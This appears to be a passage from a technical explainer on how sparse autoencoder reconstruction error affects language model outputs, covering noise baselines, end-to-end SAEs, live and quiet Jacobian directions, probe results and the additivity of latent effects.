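For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, because replacing one layer's attention output changes much less than replacing the residual stream, which contains the sum of all earlier outputs. That explains why the model's output changes less, but not why the ratio is smaller, since the random errors were as long as the SAE's errors in both cases.

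### A baseline matched to real activations

Comparing an SAE's error with evenly spread noise can make the error look unusually harmful, because much of the noise falls in directions that the model ignores. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and that the later layers respond equally to those 500 and not at all to the rest. A random error would have about half of its squared length in the ignored directions. An SAE's error would lie almost entirely in the other 500, because the SAE can reproduce a coordinate that never varies by storing it in its bias. For small errors, KL divergence is proportional to the squared length in the directions that affect the output, so the SAE's error would produce about twice the KL divergence of a random error of the same size, without being unusual in any other way.

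Gurnee listed this as one possible explanation of his result. It would produce his ratios if GPT-2 responded equally to between about 170 and 350 directions in its 768-dimensional space and ignored the rest, and if the SAE's error lay entirely in the directions GPT-2 responded to.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test with a better baseline. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier moved an activation x toward another activation x₁, in the direction x₁ − x. But this direction includes −x, so part of the effect comes from removing what the model currently represents. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. In one version, x₁ and x₂ were random draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In the other, they were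 real activations from other tokens.

Both versions changed the predictions much more than evenly spread noise did, and their effect was generally close to that of the SAE's error. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents did nearly the same damage as the baseline. At other layers, the SAE's error was sometimes more harmful than the baseline and sometimes less, according to Daniel Lee's longer write-up of the study (2024). Lee doesn't know whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers cause this variation. Engels and colleagues say Gurnee's effect disappeared under the new baseline, a description that fits layer 6 better than the other layers.

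A covariance-matched baseline could be misleading in GPT-2, where the first token in each passage makes PC1 dominate. If the covariance included those tokens, the random differences would point almost entirely along PC1. The version with real activations largely avoids this problem, because in passages of 128 tokens only about one pair in 64 includes a first token. At layer 6 the two versions had almost the same effect, so PC1 probably doesn't explain the result there.

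The new baseline shows that the damage is mostly normal for an error that lies in the directions where activations vary. Predicting the effect of an SAE's error from its length, using noise spread evenly across all directions as a guide, would still underestimate it several times over.

### When total error predicts the damage

Among similar SAEs, total squared error predicts the effect on the output well. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents while keeping the number of active ones fixed, and found that both KL divergence and the increase in next-token loss followed a power law in the squared error. These SAEs probably make similar kinds of error, so the error's direction matters less when comparing them.

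Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that a linear map of the activation can predict and the part that it can't. Using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they added each part back to the reconstruction separately. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than that. The two parts differ in predictability, and each covers many directions, so the result doesn't show that all directions matter equally.

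The relationship between the size of the error and its effect on the output no longer holds when the training objective changes. End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the SAE inserted. They generally have a large squared error but a small effect on the predictions. Their errors must therefore lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the output, at least for errors of that size.

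Lee and Heimersheim tested the effect of making the same errors longer. At layer 6, where two real activations are about 82 apart on average, the KL divergence for end-to-end SAEs stayed low up to a length of around 50 and then rose steeply. For ordinary SAEs, the curve was close to that of the matched baseline. Lee suspects that an end-to-end SAE may reach a low KL divergence by moving activations outside the region they normally occupy. If so, such an SAE could preserve the output without representing the activation faithfully.

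Even for ordinary SAEs, the curves typically began with a flat stretch before the damage grew. An error can therefore seem harmless at one length and do damage at twice that length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that such flat regions surround real activations but not artificial ones built from SAE latents, even when the combinations of latents had realistic statistics. The later layers therefore seem to depend on some structure that those statistics don't capture.

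Briefly training an SAE on the model's output can remove much of the damage its reconstruction error causes. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This reduced the increase in next-token loss by 20% to 50%. Adding small trainable adapters worked about as well, but combining the methods didn't help further. Karvonen concludes that they probably all correct the same source of error. Some scores on SAEBench's tests with labelled concepts rose and others fell, so reducing the damage to the output didn't reliably make concepts easier to find.

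### Ranking directions by their average effect

The experiments above compare whole error vectors. To compare individual directions, we can use the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to an earlier layer's activation. A small error e in the earlier activation changes the final activation by approximately Je.

The Jacobian is different for every text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over every position t where the change could occur, and over every position t′ from t onward where it could have an effect:

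J̄ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

Here h is the activation at the earlier layer. The purpose was to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that particular text. Averaging over prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency.

Noroozi and colleagues used the same matrix to rank directions. Like the unembedding matrix, J̄ has perpendicular singular vectors v₁, v₂, …, each with a gain σᵢ. Under this averaged matrix, a change of length 1 along vᵢ moves the final activation by a distance σᵢ. In Gemma-2-2B, they called the 1,536 directions with the largest gains "live" and the other 768 "quiet".

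This ranking can miss directions whose effect depends on the context. Suppose a change along one direction raises a coordinate of the final activation by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the direction counts as quiet even though it changes the activation in every text. Averaging JᵀJ instead would avoid this, because it squares the effects before averaging them. Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that a quiet direction may matter in particular contexts or at layers before the last.

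They then replaced the activation in four ways and measured the loss recovered with each, relative to setting the activation to zero. The first replacement was a standard reconstruction from an SAE trained on the full activation. The second was the exact activation without its quiet part. The third was the reconstruction from an SAE trained only on the live part, and the fourth added the exact quiet part back to that reconstruction. All the SAEs used their new design and had 16,384 latents.

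| Layer | Active latents | SAE on full activation | Exact live part, no SAE | SAE on live part | SAE on live part, plus exact quiet part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 98% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| 12 | 80 | 99% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 20 | 40 | 97% | 92% | 89% | 99% |
| 20 | 80 | 98% | 92% | 90% | 99% |

Deleting the quiet part raised the loss more than running the full activation through an SAE, even though the deletion left the 1,536 most influential directions unchanged. At layer 20, 92% of the loss was recovered after the deletion, compared with 97% or 98% with the SAE. A few percentage points of recovery can make a large difference to the model's output. If setting the activation to zero raised the loss by 10 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), 92% recovery would mean an increase of 0.8 nats. The model would give the correct token less than half its usual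 probability, taking the geometric average over tokens. At 99% recovery, the probability would fall by about a tenth.

Many weak directions can add up to a large effect. Suppose each of the 768 quiet directions has a gain of 0.1, and the activation has a coordinate of size 2 along each of them. Removing one coordinate moves the final activation by 0.2. Removing all of them moves it by 0.2 × √768, or about 5.5, because the changes are perpendicular. The gain is the effect of a change of length 1, so the damage from a larger change also depends on its length.

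The quiet part may also contain large constant values. The researchers set it to zero instead of to its average, so deleting it could disrupt massive activations, as deleting the dark directions did in LLaMA2. It is unknown whether Gemma's massive activations lie in the quiet directions. Replacing the quiet part with its average for each token position would show how much of the damage comes from losing these constant values.

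### Why probes can miss the damage

Deleting the quiet part improved probes on SAEBench's 36 classification tasks at both layers, whether the researchers kept 768, 1,152, 1,536 or 1,792 directions. On the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, probe accuracy was about the same at layer 12 and slightly higher at layer 20.

These results don't contradict the loss figures, because the researchers refit the probes after deleting the quiet part but didn't retrain the later layers, which acted like a very large set of frozen probes. "Detecting harmful requests from reconstructed activations" covers the same issue with SAE reconstructions.

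The two tests also depend on different information. SAEBench's probes classify texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment, using activations averaged over all of a text's tokens. Predicting the next word also requires details such as word order, grammar and which name came last, and the model needs them at the right token. Averaging over the text would hide the loss of many such details.

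A deletion can even help a probe that is restricted to a few coordinates, such as the SAEBench probes, which could use at most 32. If a few coordinates mix a concept with unrelated variation from the quiet directions, removing that variation makes the concept easier to detect, although the model may have relied on the variation for something else.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a probe uses variation that the model doesn't, as in Emneby and colleagues' toy transformer. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other.

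### Total error and the joint effects of latents

A separate question is whether total error predicts how reliably researchers can reason about an SAE's latents. If removing one latent lowers a model's preference for some answer by 1 and removing another lowers it by 2, removing both lowers it by 3 when the later layers respond linearly. Those layers often respond nonlinearly, so the effects may not add. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how often this kind of addition fails.

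For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed many subsets of them from the activation. They recorded a score for each subset, such as the gap between the correct and incorrect verb forms, then fitted a model that adds up the effects of individual latents. In their standard procedure, they fitted it on 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Sign error is the share of test subsets for which the fitted model predicted the wrong direction of change. Selection regret is how far the subset with the best predicted score fell short of the true best, as a fraction of the range of scores.

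The comparison covers six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3-1B on three tasks: repeating a name, choosing a verb form, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Each rank correlation below uses 1,800 measurements. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in scores that the fitted model does not explain.

| Task | FVU and sign error | FVU and selection regret | Additivity residual and sign error | Additivity residual and selection regret |
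|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Verb form | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

The FVU barely predicted either kind of failure. Its strongest correlation, −0.114, accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks and means that prompts with worse reconstructions had slightly fewer sign errors. The additivity residual predicted them better, but some correlation is expected because it summarises mistakes by the same fitted model.

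The experiment didn't test whether reconstruction error affects behavior, because it never inserted that error into the model. Ma and colleagues subtracted latents from the original activation and left everything else in place, including the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. With all 16 latents present, the model therefore received exactly its normal activation. They considered rebuilding the activation from only the selected latents, but this would have discarded the SAE's error and made different SAEs harder to compare.

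This design gives little reason to expect the FVU to matter. If the later layers responded linearly to the changes, the additive model would be perfect even for an SAE with an FVU of 90%. A bad SAE might have a slight advantage if its latents made smaller contributions, since removing them would move the activation less and the response would be closer to linear. In a related test on larger models, Ma and colleagues halved each removed contribution, and the additivity residual fell in eight of nine cases. Smaller contributions could explain the small negative correlations, but the researchers didn't test this.

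How an SAE divides an activation among its latents affects additivity. In three larger models and six tasks, the researchers mixed the 16 contributions with random rotations that preserved their sum and span. The SAE's own latents had a lower median additivity residual than the rotated versions in all 18 comparisons. For verb forms in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% for the latents and 12.0% for the rotated versions. The rotations left the reconstruction unchanged, so the FVU does not measure this difference.
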